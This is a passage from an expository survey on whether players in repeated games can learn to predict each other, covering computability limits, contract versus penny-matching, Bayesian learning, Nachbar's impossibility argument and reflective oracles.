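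With three players, one can protect another. Suppose Sally makes a different move after every different history, and Sam predicts her. A third player, the protector, sees the program that Sam names for Sally and can run it to get her future moves. Each of these moves comes from only one history, which includes Sam's moves, so the protector can name a program for Sam even if Sally doesn't try to predict him.

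If Sally sometimes makes the same move after different histories, the protector may no longer be able to identify the correct history. But if at most *k* histories lead to the same move, it can still offer *k* guesses, one of which must be correct.

These defences depend on everyone knowing where to find each prediction. Skapinakis suggests two ways around them in games with more than two players. Sam might be free to list his predictions in any order, so that Sally doesn't know which one is about her. Or several players might split a prediction among themselves and communicate in secret.

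### Good scientific method as a weakness

The Sally who can't be secretly predicted makes guesses that a careful scientist might avoid. T(*a*) may contradict Sam's past moves or run forever on every input until he predicts her. Skapinakis therefore considers players that must follow some principle from the philosophy of science, and finds that a predictor can exploit each principle.

Suppose first that every guess Sally makes has to fit all of Sam's moves so far. Sam can then force her to keep changing her guess. If she has made three different guesses, he writes four versions of a correct program for her moves and uses her code to compute how she would respond to each. No guess can fit two different moves by Sam in the same round, so her four responses would all differ, and at least one would be a guess she hasn't made before. Sam plays the version that leads to that guess. If he does this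 every round, he predicts her while she never settles on one program, or even on finitely many.

Sally's guesses can still always fit the data if we change T so that the program also contains the record of Sam's past moves and returns those moves for past rounds. She still predicts everyone who predicts her. In the matching game, requiring a guess that fits every possible record gave Sam a way to coordinate, but here it lets him control how often Sally changes her mind.

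A second principle, which Skapinakis connects with Karl Popper's demand that hypotheses be refutable, is that each guess must return an answer for at least one round still to come. Sam can predict any Sally who obeys it without her predicting him. He needs only two correct programs for her moves:

1. Compute the guess that Sally is about to make.
2. Run that guess on all the coming rounds in parallel until it returns an answer for one of them.
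3. In that round, play whichever of the two programs the guess did not return.
4. Start again with Sally's next guess.

Both of Sam's programs are always correct, but he refutes infinitely many of Sally's guesses. The strategy also works if Sally names only programs that compute total functions, since each returns an answer for every future round.

The third principle is a form of Ockham's razor. Sally must end up with programs that are not much larger than the smallest one for Sam's moves, and a fixed computable function determines how much larger they can be. Sam's own program gives an upper bound on that smallest size, so he can calculate a size above which her guesses don't count. Only finitely many programs are within that size, and he tries to refute them one after another by switching between two correct programs.

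A short program may never return an answer, which can prevent Sam from moving. Before choosing a move, he simulates how Sally would continue if he kept naming the same program, and tests her guesses for longer and longer. If this search never ends, he never makes his move, so he isn't a total player. In that case, a different player succeeds by playing as Sam did up to that round and naming the same program from then on. Sally's guesses about this player keep being wrong because they return no answer for that round. So every Sally who follows Ockham's razor has a secretive predictor, although the proof gives no general way to tell which of these players it is.

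In all three cases, we build Sam from Sally's code. Skapinakis concedes that this is "somewhat strange" and defends it as a way to show that a given strategy can't work against every player. The results don't imply that a stranger who knows only Sally's moves could exploit her principles.

### No payoffs and no clock

The model has no reward for predicting a partner or for staying hidden, and no penalty for a wrong guess. We therefore can't use it to work out when Sam should want secrecy, or whether Sally should care that he has predicted her. Every player in the model also sees the whole record. Skapinakis leaves open what happens if teams can talk in private or if players see different parts of the record.

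Most of these results also ignore computing time. One exception is a theorem that players whose computing time may grow quadratically can learn strictly more than players limited to linear time. But even a player that names its programs quickly may name programs that run very slowly. Suppose Sam predicts the Sally who plays T(*a*) by naming a program that simulates their game. To find his move in round 10, her program must first find her own move in round 11, so it simulates the game up to that round. Unless the simulation runs faster than the game, she would find out sooner by waiting for Sam to move.

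## Is a model of the partner needed when the aim is a high payoff?

In the matching game, Sam succeeds once he can predict Sally's next move, because he can play the same one. If only some matches have a payoff, he may predict every move correctly and still earn nothing. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) compares two games that differ in a single payoff.

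### Penny-matching and contract

In *penny-matching*, Sam earns 1 whenever the two moves match. In *contract*, he earns 1 only if both players play 1, just as a contract is valid only when both parties sign.

| | Sam's payoff in penny-matching | Sam's payoff in contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both play 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both play 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The moves differ | 0 | 0 |

In penny-matching, Sam has a move that earns the maximum whichever move Sally plays, though which move that is depends on hers. In the contract game, he earns nothing in any round in which she plays 0, even if he knows her move in advance, so he has to use his earlier moves to get her to play 1 often.

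Freund and colleagues compare Sam's average payoff with the best that any strategy could earn against the same partner. They also require the computing time and number of rounds he needs to grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the partner's size and of the accuracy required. Working through a list of programs does not meet this requirement, because there are more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits.

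Suppose Sam has an efficient prediction method that makes at most *m* mistakes against any partner in some class, however long the game lasts. In penny-matching, he loses at most *m* rounds, so his average loss after *N* rounds is at most *m*/*N*. With *m* = 50, that is 0.05 a round after 1,000 rounds and 0.00005 after a million. In the contract game, the same bound doesn't guarantee Sam any payoff, because if Sally plays 0 forever, he can predict every move correctly and still earn nothing.

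Efficient prediction isn't always possible, even if Sally only looks at recent moves. Her rule could be a circuit of moderate size that computes a pseudo-random function, whose outputs no efficient method can tell apart from coin flips.

### A winning cycle instead of a model

Fortnow and Whang's strategy lets a player, Sam, win penny-matching against a finite automaton, Sally, without a full model of her. It finds a *penny-matching cycle*, a repeating sequence of moves in which Sam wins every round. Such a cycle always exists because Sally's state determines her move, which determines Sam's winning move, which in turn determines her next state. If she has *n* states and Sam keeps winning, she returns to an earlier state within *n* rounds, and from then on both players repeat the same moves forever.

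To find one, their strategy starts with a guess for *n*. Once Sam has built a continuation of about *n*² + 3*n* winning moves, he looks for the shortest block that repeats throughout the last *n*² of them, then keeps playing that block. For a guess of ten states, he needs about 130 winning moves and checks the last 100. If he loses while repeating the block, his guess was too low, so he doubles it and starts over.

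The same cycle can be worthless in contract. Suppose Sally is a combination lock that plays 0 until Sam has played 1 three times in a row. Then "always 0" wins every round of penny-matching but earns nothing in contract. In contract, Sam has to explore until he finds a group of states in which she often plays 1, although he may still not need to learn her whole rule.

### Partners that respond to sacrifices

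Freund and colleagues also studied partners in contract that are easy to predict but require planning. They call a round a *sacrifice* if Sally plays 1 and Sam plays 0, because Sam gives up a payoff he could have had. A *past-sacrifice* partner has an index set S of whole numbers. It plays 1 if there was a sacrifice exactly *i* rounds ago for some *i* in S, and 0 otherwise. To get the game going, we count round 0, just before the first round, as a sacrifice.

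Let S be {2, 4}, so Sally plays 1 if there was a sacrifice two or four rounds ago. She always plays 0 in odd rounds, because the chain of sacrifices starts in round 0 and she only looks back an even number of rounds. The table shows the even rounds for three of Sam's strategies.

| Round | Sam always plays 1 | Sam always plays 0 | Sam uses the two-phase method below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | payoff | sacrifice | payoff |
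| 4 | payoff | sacrifice | sacrifice |
| 6 | Sally plays 0 | sacrifice | sacrifice |
| 8 | Sally plays 0 | sacrifice | payoff |
| 10 | Sally plays 0 | sacrifice | sacrifice |
| 12 | Sally plays 0 | sacrifice | payoff |

If Sam always plays 1, he collects twice from the sacrifice in round 0. After that, Sally has no sacrifice to respond to, so she plays 0 forever. A Sam who predicts her perfectly and always matches her does no better, because he also plays 1 whenever she does. He wins every round of penny-matching, but his average payoff in contract falls towards 0.

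The damage is permanent even though Sally looks back only four rounds. Her rule depends on her own recent moves as well as Sam's, so she can play 1 only if she has played 1 recently.

This also limits what any strategy can earn. Whenever Sally plays 1, she is responding to a sacrifice, which was itself possible only because of an earlier sacrifice, and so on back to round 0. So the round number is a sum of members of S, and therefore a multiple of *g*, the greatest common divisor of S. Sally can play 1 in at most one of every *g* rounds, so Sam's long-run average is at most 1/*g*. For S = {2, 4}, the bound is 1/2.

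The bound is also 1/2 for {6, 10}. If Sam always plays 0 against this partner, the sacrifices come in rounds 6, 10, 12, 16, 18, 20 and every even round after that. Round 14 is missing because 14 is not a sum of 6s and 10s. Freund and colleagues prove that if Sam keeps playing 0, the gaps always fill within *ℓ*³ rounds, where *ℓ* is the number of past rounds that Sally takes into account.

Their method has a sacrifice phase and a payoff phase, after a short search for the two smallest members of S:

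1. Play 1 until Sally first plays 1. The number of that round is the smallest member, *i*.
2. Play 0 until she plays 1 again. The number of that round is the second smallest member, *j*.
3. Keep playing 0 until the gaps have filled. The interval between sacrifices is then *g*.
4. From then on, only every *g*-th round matters. Let *d* be (*j* − *i*)/*g*. In these rounds, play 0 *d* times, then 1 *d* times, and repeat this forever.

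Sam has to play 1 in round *i*, because a 0 there would create a new sacrifice. Sally's next 1 might then be a response to that sacrifice rather than to the one in round 0.

Step 4 works because the rounds *i* and *j* back are *d* of the relevant rounds apart. In a pattern of *d* sacrifices followed by *d* payoffs, exactly one of them is a sacrifice, so Sally plays 1 every time. Sam collects in half of these rounds and earns 1/(2*g*) on average, which is at least half the optimum because the optimum is at most 1/*g*. (If S has only one member, no strategy can collect more than once, so the long-run optimum is 0.)

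With {2, 4}, *g* is 2 and *d* is 1, so Sam earns 0.25. This is the best possible long-run average, because Sally would stop playing 1 if he collected in two even rounds in a row. With {2, 4, 6, …, 20}, he could collect in nine of every ten even rounds and earn 0.45, but the two-phase method still earns him only 0.25.

Sam must therefore discover *i*, *j* and *g*, but he doesn't need to know the other members of S or how many there are. He plays the payoff phase the same way against {2, 4}, {2, 4, 6} and {2, 4, 100}. But *g* depends on all the members. For {2, 4, 7}, *g* is 1, so *d* is 2 and he earns 1/2. If he knew how many members S has, he could find them all in a similar way and often earn more. If he doesn't know, Freund and colleagues see no clear way for him to look for more members without risking the loss of every sacrifice in Sally's memory.

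### When matching is the best way to earn

Matching can also be the best strategy in contract. Suppose Sally plays 1 only if the share of past rounds in which both played 0 is more than half the share in which both played 1. If Sam always plays 1, both shares stay at 0 and she never plays 1. If he always matches her, they play 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on, and he earns 2/3 on average. No strategy can earn more in the long run, because she plays 0 whenever both have played 1 in more than 2/3 of past rounds.

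Freund and colleagues prove that matching is optimal against a family of such partners, and that Sam can learn to match them efficiently. In the simplest case, Sally plays 1 as long as Sam has earned a payoff in less than some fixed fraction of the rounds. Sam keeps track of the range in which this threshold may lie and predicts Sally's next move as if the threshold were in the middle, so every mistake at least halves the range.

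After *N* rounds, all the fractions he has seen have denominators of at most *N*, so the range is still wider than 1/*N*². He has made fewer than 2 log₂ *N* mistakes, or at most 39 in a million rounds. If the observed fractions could be arbitrarily close together, the mistakes might never stop. As it is, he gets close to the best payoff without having to determine the threshold exactly.

### Automata that flip coins

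Suppose Sally is an automaton that chooses her move by flipping a coin, whose bias may depend on her state. Sam's move still determines her next state. Such a partner can be hard to exploit even in penny-matching. For example, she might be a combination lock that flips a fair coin in every round until Sam finds the secret sequence, and then always plays 1. The search can take as long as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and until it succeeds Sam wins only half the rounds on average.

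Freund and colleagues exclude such partners by limiting the *cover time*, the number of random moves needed for Sally to have a more than one-half chance of visiting every state, whatever state she starts in. If the cover time is polynomial in the number of states, an efficient method comes close to the best payoff in any game of this kind.

The method tries to build an approximate copy of the automaton and then plays the best cycle of moves against the copy. Sam sees Sally's moves but not her state, so he repeats a fixed sequence of moves many times to tell when she has returned to an earlier state. If she has *n* states, then after *n* repetitions the states in which she starts the sequence recur in a cycle of at most *n* states. If the cycle has length 3, for example, Sam can average her moves over every third repetition to estimate the biases of the coins she flips during the sequence.

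He doesn't know the length of the cycle, so he tries every length up to *n*. For each candidate, he also computes the averages for twice that length, three times, and so on up to *n* times. One of these multiples is also a multiple of the true length, so its averages are reliable. If all the averages agree, the candidate's are reliable too, even if it is not the true length.

If Sam's sequence is suitable, he can use the estimated biases to tell which state Sally has reached. Otherwise, he either earns close to the optimum anyway or discovers that the sequence is unsuitable and extends it. Even with this method, he may therefore earn a high payoff without ever getting a good model of her.

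Partners outside this class can keep Sam from measuring anything reliably. Loftin and Oliehoek ruled out vengeful strategies by requiring that, whenever Alice sticks to a given move, her long-run average payoff is the same regardless of what happened before. Even so, for any learning method Alice uses, there is a Bob against whom she does worse than the best fixed move would. This Bob keeps increasing how long she must stick to a move before he settles down. In a coordination game with ten moves and payoffs between 0 and 1, her shortfall can be at least about 0.32 a round.

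*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that no method can learn from a reasonable amount of play if the opponent's memory is unlimited, so some limit on memory is necessary. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) points out that limiting the opponent to a short memory may not be enough, because players can carry information forward in their moves. The past-sacrifice partners do this with their chain of sacrifices.

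### Knowing the partner's rule

Even with Sally's complete description, Sam may be unable to work out what to do. If she is an automaton that also chooses its next state at random, Freund and colleagues show that even approximating the best average payoff is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and researchers generally believe that some of these problems take more than polynomial time. The result holds for an error of order 1/√*n* with *n* states, and for every game in which the payoffs are not all equal.

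Sally's rule can also be a short formula. In multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, each move has a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far, and the player chooses moves with probabilities proportional to their weights. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) considers an opponent who knows both players' payoffs and the exact formula. It proves that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method for planning the opponent's moves falls short of the best sequence in some games by at least a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts. The proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem in the payoffs, so a good sequence of moves would give a good tour.

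*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to a broad class of learners that rarely choose a move whose past payoffs are far below another's. Letting the opponent randomise doesn't help.

They also show that the problem is easy in zero-sum games, where one player gains what the other loses. Sam can compute the learner's probabilities for the next round and choose the move with the highest expected payoff against them. His total falls short of the optimum by at most the learner's *regret*, which is how much more the learner could have gained by playing the best fixed move throughout. For standard learners, regret per round shrinks towards zero. As in penny-matching, Sam can respond to each prediction without planning ahead.

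### Programs with no computable best response

With unlimited computing time, Sam could solve all the problems in the previous section by trying every plan for the given number of rounds. In an infinite game, even unlimited time may not be enough. A *best response* to Sally is a strategy that earns at least as high a long-run average payoff against her as any other strategy. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructed one computable strategy that has no best response and another that has best responses, none of which is computable.

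Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, determined exactly which games give Sally a computable strategy to which Sam has no computable best response. They are the games in which one of her moves keeps Sam below his highest payoff in the game, whatever he plays. In contract, playing 0 is such a move. In penny-matching she has no such move, and Sam can always compute a best response by running her program and matching her.

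A small example in contract shows that a best response may not exist. Sally plays 0 until Sam first plays 1, in round *t*. After that, she plays 0 in one of every *t* + 1 rounds and 1 in the others. If Sam waits until round 9, he can earn 9/10 on average, and if he waits until round 99, he can earn 99/100. Waiting longer is always better, but if he waits forever, he earns nothing.

Dargaj and Simonsen construct a strategy that has a best response but no computable one. In it, Sally tests Sam with questions that no program can answer reliably. The following version for contract places the tests in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as in one of their proofs. We number all programs from 1.

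1. In round 2^*t*, Sam has to answer question *t*: what does program *t* return when its input is its own number?
2. His move is his answer. If the program returns 0, the right answer is 1. If it returns anything else, the right answer is 0. If it runs forever, both answers are right.
3. In round *N*, Sally runs the programs for all past questions for *N* steps each. She checks Sam's answers for those that have finished.
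4. She plays 0 if she finds a wrong answer, and 1 otherwise.

Sally is a total player because she always stops after *N* steps. Once she finds a wrong answer, she finds it again in every later round, so she plays 0 forever.

If Sam could answer every question correctly and played 1 in all other rounds, Sally would always play 1. He would miss a payoff only in test rounds, and the first million rounds include 19 of those. His long-run average would be 1, the maximum, so this strategy is a best response.

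No computable player can always answer correctly. Suppose some computable player C did. Sally would then play 1 in every round, so we could write a program that, on input *t*, runs C on a history of 1s of length 2^*t* − 1 and returns its move. This program has some number *k*. In round 2^*k*, C's move is what program *k* returns on input *k*. The right answer is 1 if C plays 0 and 0 if C plays 1, so C is wrong either way, which contradicts our assumption.

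So every computable player eventually gives a wrong answer or stalls. Its long-run average payoff is 0, although a strategy that no program can compute would average 1. Sally's code doesn't help Sam. He can use it to compute how she will respond to any finite series of his moves, but he can't compute which of his answers she will eventually find to be wrong.

The grace period in Fortnow and Whang's standard would allow this failure, because no strategy can earn more once Sally has started to play 0 forever. They therefore built a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma that keeps testing and punishes for a limited time. It runs in polynomial time and plays in phases, each twice as long as the one before. When it finds a wrong answer, it defects for a whole phase, and every computable player triggers infinitely many such phases by answering wrongly.

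By the end of each of these phases, Sam has earned at most 1 per round in about half of the rounds so far and at most 4 per round in the rest. His long-run average is therefore at most 2.5, while a strategy that no program can compute earns 4. A grace period does not remove this gap, because Sally always returns to cooperating and Sam could still earn 4 by answering correctly from then on.

Dargaj and Simonsen show that Sally can have a reason to play such a strange strategy, because it can be part of an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is possible if Sam has at least two moves and some equilibrium of the repeated game gives him a higher payoff than the lowest one Sally could force on him. The equilibrium can also be subgame-perfect, meaning that the two strategies remain in equilibrium after every possible history. In that version, the punishments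 again end after a finite time.

The problem that arises with long-run averages also arises when later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996), Nachbar and Zame found that for games resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have best responses, but none that are computable. Every finite automaton, by contrast, has a best response that is also a finite automaton, and a program can always find one.

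## Do players who reason from beliefs learn each other's strategies?

So far, Sam has predicted Sally by following one hypothesis at a time or by taking a vote. A Bayesian player assigns a probability to every strategy his partner might have. After each round, he multiplies each strategy's probability by the chance that it would have made the move he just saw, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. He chooses his own strategy to maximise his expected discounted payoff, where each round counts a fixed fraction as much as the one before. Strategies may now flip coins, and they need not be computable unless stated otherwise.

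*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved that players who reason from beliefs eventually predict the future path of play accurately if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use. Their play then ends up close to that of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs.

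### Why a grain of truth is enough

The simplest kind of compatibility is a *grain of truth*, which means Sam gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy Sally really uses.

Suppose her strategy is deterministic and Sam initially gives it a probability of 1/1,000. Before each round, he gives some probability to the move that she then makes. The product of these probabilities is the probability he gave in advance to her whole record. It never falls below 1/1,000, because her real strategy predicts every one of her moves with certainty. As with weighted voting, this limits his errors, so he can give her actual move a probability of 1/2 or less in at most nine rounds.

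The product also never rises, so it settles at some positive number. From some round on, the remaining factors multiplied together are therefore close to 1, which means Sam is nearly certain of everything Sally will do for the rest of the game.

If Sally flips coins to choose her moves, we can divide the probability that Sam's belief gives to the record by the record's true probability. On average, this ratio does not rise from one round to the next, and a positive ratio with this property converges with probability 1. The grain of truth keeps the ratio away from zero, so Sam's probability for each new move must approach the true one. Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 merging-of-opinions theorem extends this agreement from the next move to the whole future.

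Merging requires less than a grain of truth. Nachbar (1996) explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that *absolute continuity* is sufficient. This condition holds if every set of infinite paths that has positive probability under the real strategies also has positive probability under Sam's strategy and his belief about Sally's. For example, suppose both always play 1, but Sam is certain that Sally would switch to 0 forever if he played 0. He gives her real strategy zero probability, but he still expects the path that occurs, so absolute continuity holds and his predictions are perfect.

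Absolute continuity fails if Sam thinks that Sally flips a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, but she always plays 1. After 98 rounds, he gives probability 99/100 to another 1, but only 1/2 to another 99 in a row and 0 to her playing 1 forever. His forecasts for any fixed number of coming rounds become accurate as play continues, but his forecast for the infinite future never does.

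### Beliefs that no evidence can change

Sam learns the path of play here, but he can still be wrong about the strategy. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how wrong he can be. Both players earn 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. Each round's payoffs count 0.9 times as much as those of the round before.

Sam thinks Sally is one of two types. The trusting type always cooperates. The strict type cooperates until Sam defects, then defects forever. He gives the strict type a probability of 0.6. The table shows his total discounted payoff.

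| | Strict Sally | Trusting Sally | Sam's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Sam always defects | 13 | 40 | 23.8 |

Sam therefore cooperates. After *n* rounds of cooperation, Bayes' rule gives the strict type the probability

0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6.

Both types were certain to cooperate in all those rounds, so the evidence does not favour either. If Sally is trusting, Sam predicts her correctly in every round, keeps believing that she is probably strict, and never finds out that he could have earned 40.

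Bayes' rule does let Sam tell apart strategies that differ on the path of play. Suppose he had also given a probability of 0.2 to a careless Sally who defects at random in one round out of ten, and had split the rest between the strict and trusting types in the same proportion as before. The careless type's probability would fall to 0.08 after ten rounds of cooperation and to about 0.001 after 50. The ratio of the strict type's probability to the trusting type's would still be three to two.

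The same calculation applies to programs. Two programs for the same player always predict the same moves, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If Sam favours the shorter one at the end, it is because he favoured it from the start.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Suppose Sam follows the strict rule, and Sally, who is trusting, is sure that he does. Always cooperating is then a best response to her belief, because defecting would lower her payoff by 17. Both players maximise their expected payoffs, and neither sees anything unexpected. In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term *self-confirming equilibrium* for situations like this, in which each player's strategy is a best response to a belief that is correct on the path of play but may be wrong off it.

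The two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because Sam would gain by defecting. But two strict players would produce the same path, and they are in equilibrium, since either would get 13 instead of 30 by defecting. Nachbar describes a general way to construct such an equilibrium, by changing each strategy off the path to fit what the other player believes. Under Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play therefore comes to look like a Nash equilibrium, although the players' actual strategies may not form one.

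With three players, the repair can fail. Suppose Sam and Sally each earn 1 as long as both stick to a routine. If either breaks it, Bob learns only that someone did, and chooses whether Sam gets 3 and Sally nothing or the other way round. Sam expects Bob to favour Sally, and Sally expects him to favour Sam, so neither breaks the routine. No Nash equilibrium produces this behaviour, because whatever Bob's strategy, Sam or Sally would earn at least 1.5 on average by breaking the routine. Kalai and Lehrer avoid the problem by assuming that all players see every move and that each treats the others' strategies as independent. If Bob could see who broke the routine, he could give that player nothing, as that player expects.

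### Nachbar's objection

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not explain why beliefs should be compatible with the strategies players choose. The diagonal construction shows that no belief is compatible with every strategy. So the strategies that Sally's partner can learn to predict must include the one she finds optimal.

One of Nachbar's examples is the matching game. Suppose Sam and Sally each assign probability 1/3 to each of three strategies the other might be using: "always 0", "always 1" and flipping a fair coin in every round. The two opening moves look equally good, and Sam happens to play 0 while Sally plays 1. Sam now expects Sally to play 1 again with probability 5/6, so he switches to 1. Sally switches to 0 by the same reasoning.

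| Round | Sam | Sally | Match | Each player's probability, before the round, that the other flips coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | no | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |

After round 2, each player has seen the other make both moves, and of the three strategies they consider, only flipping a coin can explain that. Each is now certain that the other is flipping a coin, so neither move looks better and they have no reason to change what they are doing. They never coordinate, even though every move they make is optimal given their beliefs. This happens because the best response to these beliefs, copying the partner's opening move, is not one of the three strategies.

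Nachbar proved that adding more strategies does not solve the problem, as long as one adds them even-handedly. He calls the strategies that players regard as ordinary *conventional*, and makes two demands on Sam's belief:

- Sam learns to predict the path whenever both players use conventional strategies.
- At least one conventional strategy is a best response to his belief.

The conventional sets must also be *neutral*. The choice of sets must not depend on the payoffs, and it must treat both players and all moves alike. A set must contain simple variants of its members, such as the strategy that plays 0 wherever another plays 1, and it must not shrink when a player gets additional moves. For every randomising strategy, it must contain a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomising strategy might make.

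In any game where neither player has a move that is always at least as good as the alternatives, no belief meets both requirements if the players are impatient enough. In the matching game and in Matching Pennies, no belief meets both requirements however patient the players are.

The proof for the matching game also uses a diagonal construction. For any deterministic conventional strategy Sam might use, neutrality implies that Sally has a conventional strategy that always makes the opposite move. If Sam can learn to predict the resulting path of play, he eventually foresees that he will keep failing to match her. Flipping a coin would match her half the time, so his strategy is not a best response. Randomising strategies do not avoid this problem, because one can be a best response only if every deterministic strategy it might turn into is also a best response.

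The set of all total players is neutral. If Sam's belief gives weight to every total player, no total player is even an approximate best response to it. Such a belief can't be computable, because there is no computable list of all total players. If Sam's belief is computable, he can compute an approximate best response, since discounting makes the distant future negligible. But then his belief leaves out some total players, possibly including Sally's strategy.

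Nachbar claims only that caution alone cannot guarantee successful prediction. Prediction can still succeed with some sets of strategies that are not neutral. Kalai and Lehrer give an example for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their set contains, for each round *t*, the strategy that cooperates until round *t* or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the strict strategy, which has no such deadline. Whatever belief Sam has about these strategies, one of them is a best response. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example no longer works if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move.

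### Payoffs that are slightly uncertain

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, allow any beliefs and any way of learning from past moves. In Matching Pennies, they add a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins. Both players know the continuous distribution of these amounts, but each knows only their own payoffs. A player *learns to predict* if the average squared error of the probabilities they assign to their opponent's next move goes to zero.

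If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose both predict each other's moves well. If Sam were sure to play 1, Sally would foresee it and play 0, but Sam would foresee that and switch to 0. No pair of fixed moves is stable, so at least one player must randomise. But a player who always maximises expected payoff randomises only when both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. For example, if Sam earns 1.02 for matching on 1, 0.99 for matching on 0 and −1 for a miss, he randomises only if he expects Sally to play 1 with probability exactly 199/401.

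Sam's forecasts depend on his initial belief and the record, but not on his own payoffs, which give him no information about Sally. Each round has only finitely many possible records, so we could list every forecast he might ever make. The probability that his random payoffs require a number on this list is zero.

Patient players could try to influence each other through long conditional patterns. Foster and Young show that good prediction would push both players' expected future payoffs close to zero. If either then clearly favoured one move, the other could exploit it, so both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. Such randomising again requires an exact equality between payoffs, which has probability zero.

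The theorem depends on strict maximisation, because a player who accepts slightly less than the best payoff can randomise without being exactly indifferent. It concerns only what the players can predict, so an outside observer may still see each move come up about as often as in equilibrium. This happens in Matching Pennies when both players predict from past frequencies.

Small random amounts do not cause this problem in the matching game, because "always 1" against "always 1" remains an equilibrium. Foster and Young extend their result to all finite games by using normally distributed amounts, but the failure then occurs only with positive probability. This failure depends on amounts large enough to turn the game into something like Matching Pennies.

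### An oracle for programs that predict each other

If Sam predicts Sally by running her program, and she predicts him by running his, neither program ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced an imaginary device, called an oracle, that avoids this. Programs that flip coins can query the oracle about, for example, whether program T plays 1 after a given history with probability greater than *p*, and T may query the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if T's probability of playing 1 is above *p*, and no if T's probability of playing 0 is above 1 − *p*. Otherwise, it may answer at random.

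Leike and colleagues show how an oracle that can answer randomly avoids the contradiction in the diagonal construction. Suppose a player asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to play 1, then plays 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the player would always play 0, and always answering no would be wrong, because the player would always play 1. The only consistent oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, so the player plays each move half the time.

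The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. If a program plays 1 with probability 0.3, plays 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never answers, the oracle assigns it a definite probability of playing 1, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. We can find this probability as precisely as we like by asking the oracle about successive values of *p*. This turns every program into a player that always returns a move. The completed list of programs contains every total player, along with many players that need the oracle.

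Sam can now spread his belief over the whole list, and his best response is on the list too. Say he scales his payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and expects 0.62 if he plays 1 next and 0.58 if he plays 0. He writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.62 − 0.58 + 1)/2 = 0.52, then asks the oracle whether that probability is more than 1/2. It answers yes, so he plays 1. If the two payoffs are equal, the oracle may answer either way, and both moves are optimal. Sally's belief covers the same list, so each player's belief gives some weight to the other's strategy.

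In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) used this to prove that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players in any computable repeated game they know. They say the 2016 paper did not state or prove this case fully correctly.

They also explain why the impossibility results do not apply. The class violates Nachbar's requirement about deterministic strategies because it contains a player that, in round *t*, queries the oracle about program *t* and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic member of the class is some program *t*, so in round *t* it makes a move that this player is certain not to make. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can be any real number, whereas the payoffs here are computable, and the oracle can make the values of two moves exactly equal.

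Although these beliefs are about programs, the players still learn the path of play rather than each other's programs. Leike and colleagues note that the players generally do not learn to predict what would happen after histories that never occur, and that this is unavoidable if the environment is unknown.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues constructed one that is *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to the right answers, but with no way to tell how close each one is. Sam would have to act on one of these approximations.

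All players also have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify in general, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. This requirement also leaves part of Nachbar's objection unanswered. He argued that players can both predict and optimise only if they start out partly in equilibrium, and players who share a rule for breaking ties do start out that way.

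### When the game itself is unknown

If Sam doesn't know the game either, a grain of truth may not be enough. In an example by Leike and colleagues, Sam and Sally play Matching Pennies without knowing that this is the game. Sam, who wins when the moves match, plays 1, 1, 0 over and over, and Sally always plays 1. He wins two-thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing 1. Neither player experiments, because each believes that any departure from their routine will very probably mean earning nothing ever again.

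*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem by making players explore. Sam picks a possible environment at random, weighted by his current probabilities, and plays the best strategy for that environment for a while before picking again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this over the oracle's class, then for any margin, however small, the probability that each player's strategy is within that margin of a best response approaches 1.

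### Players that also predict themselves

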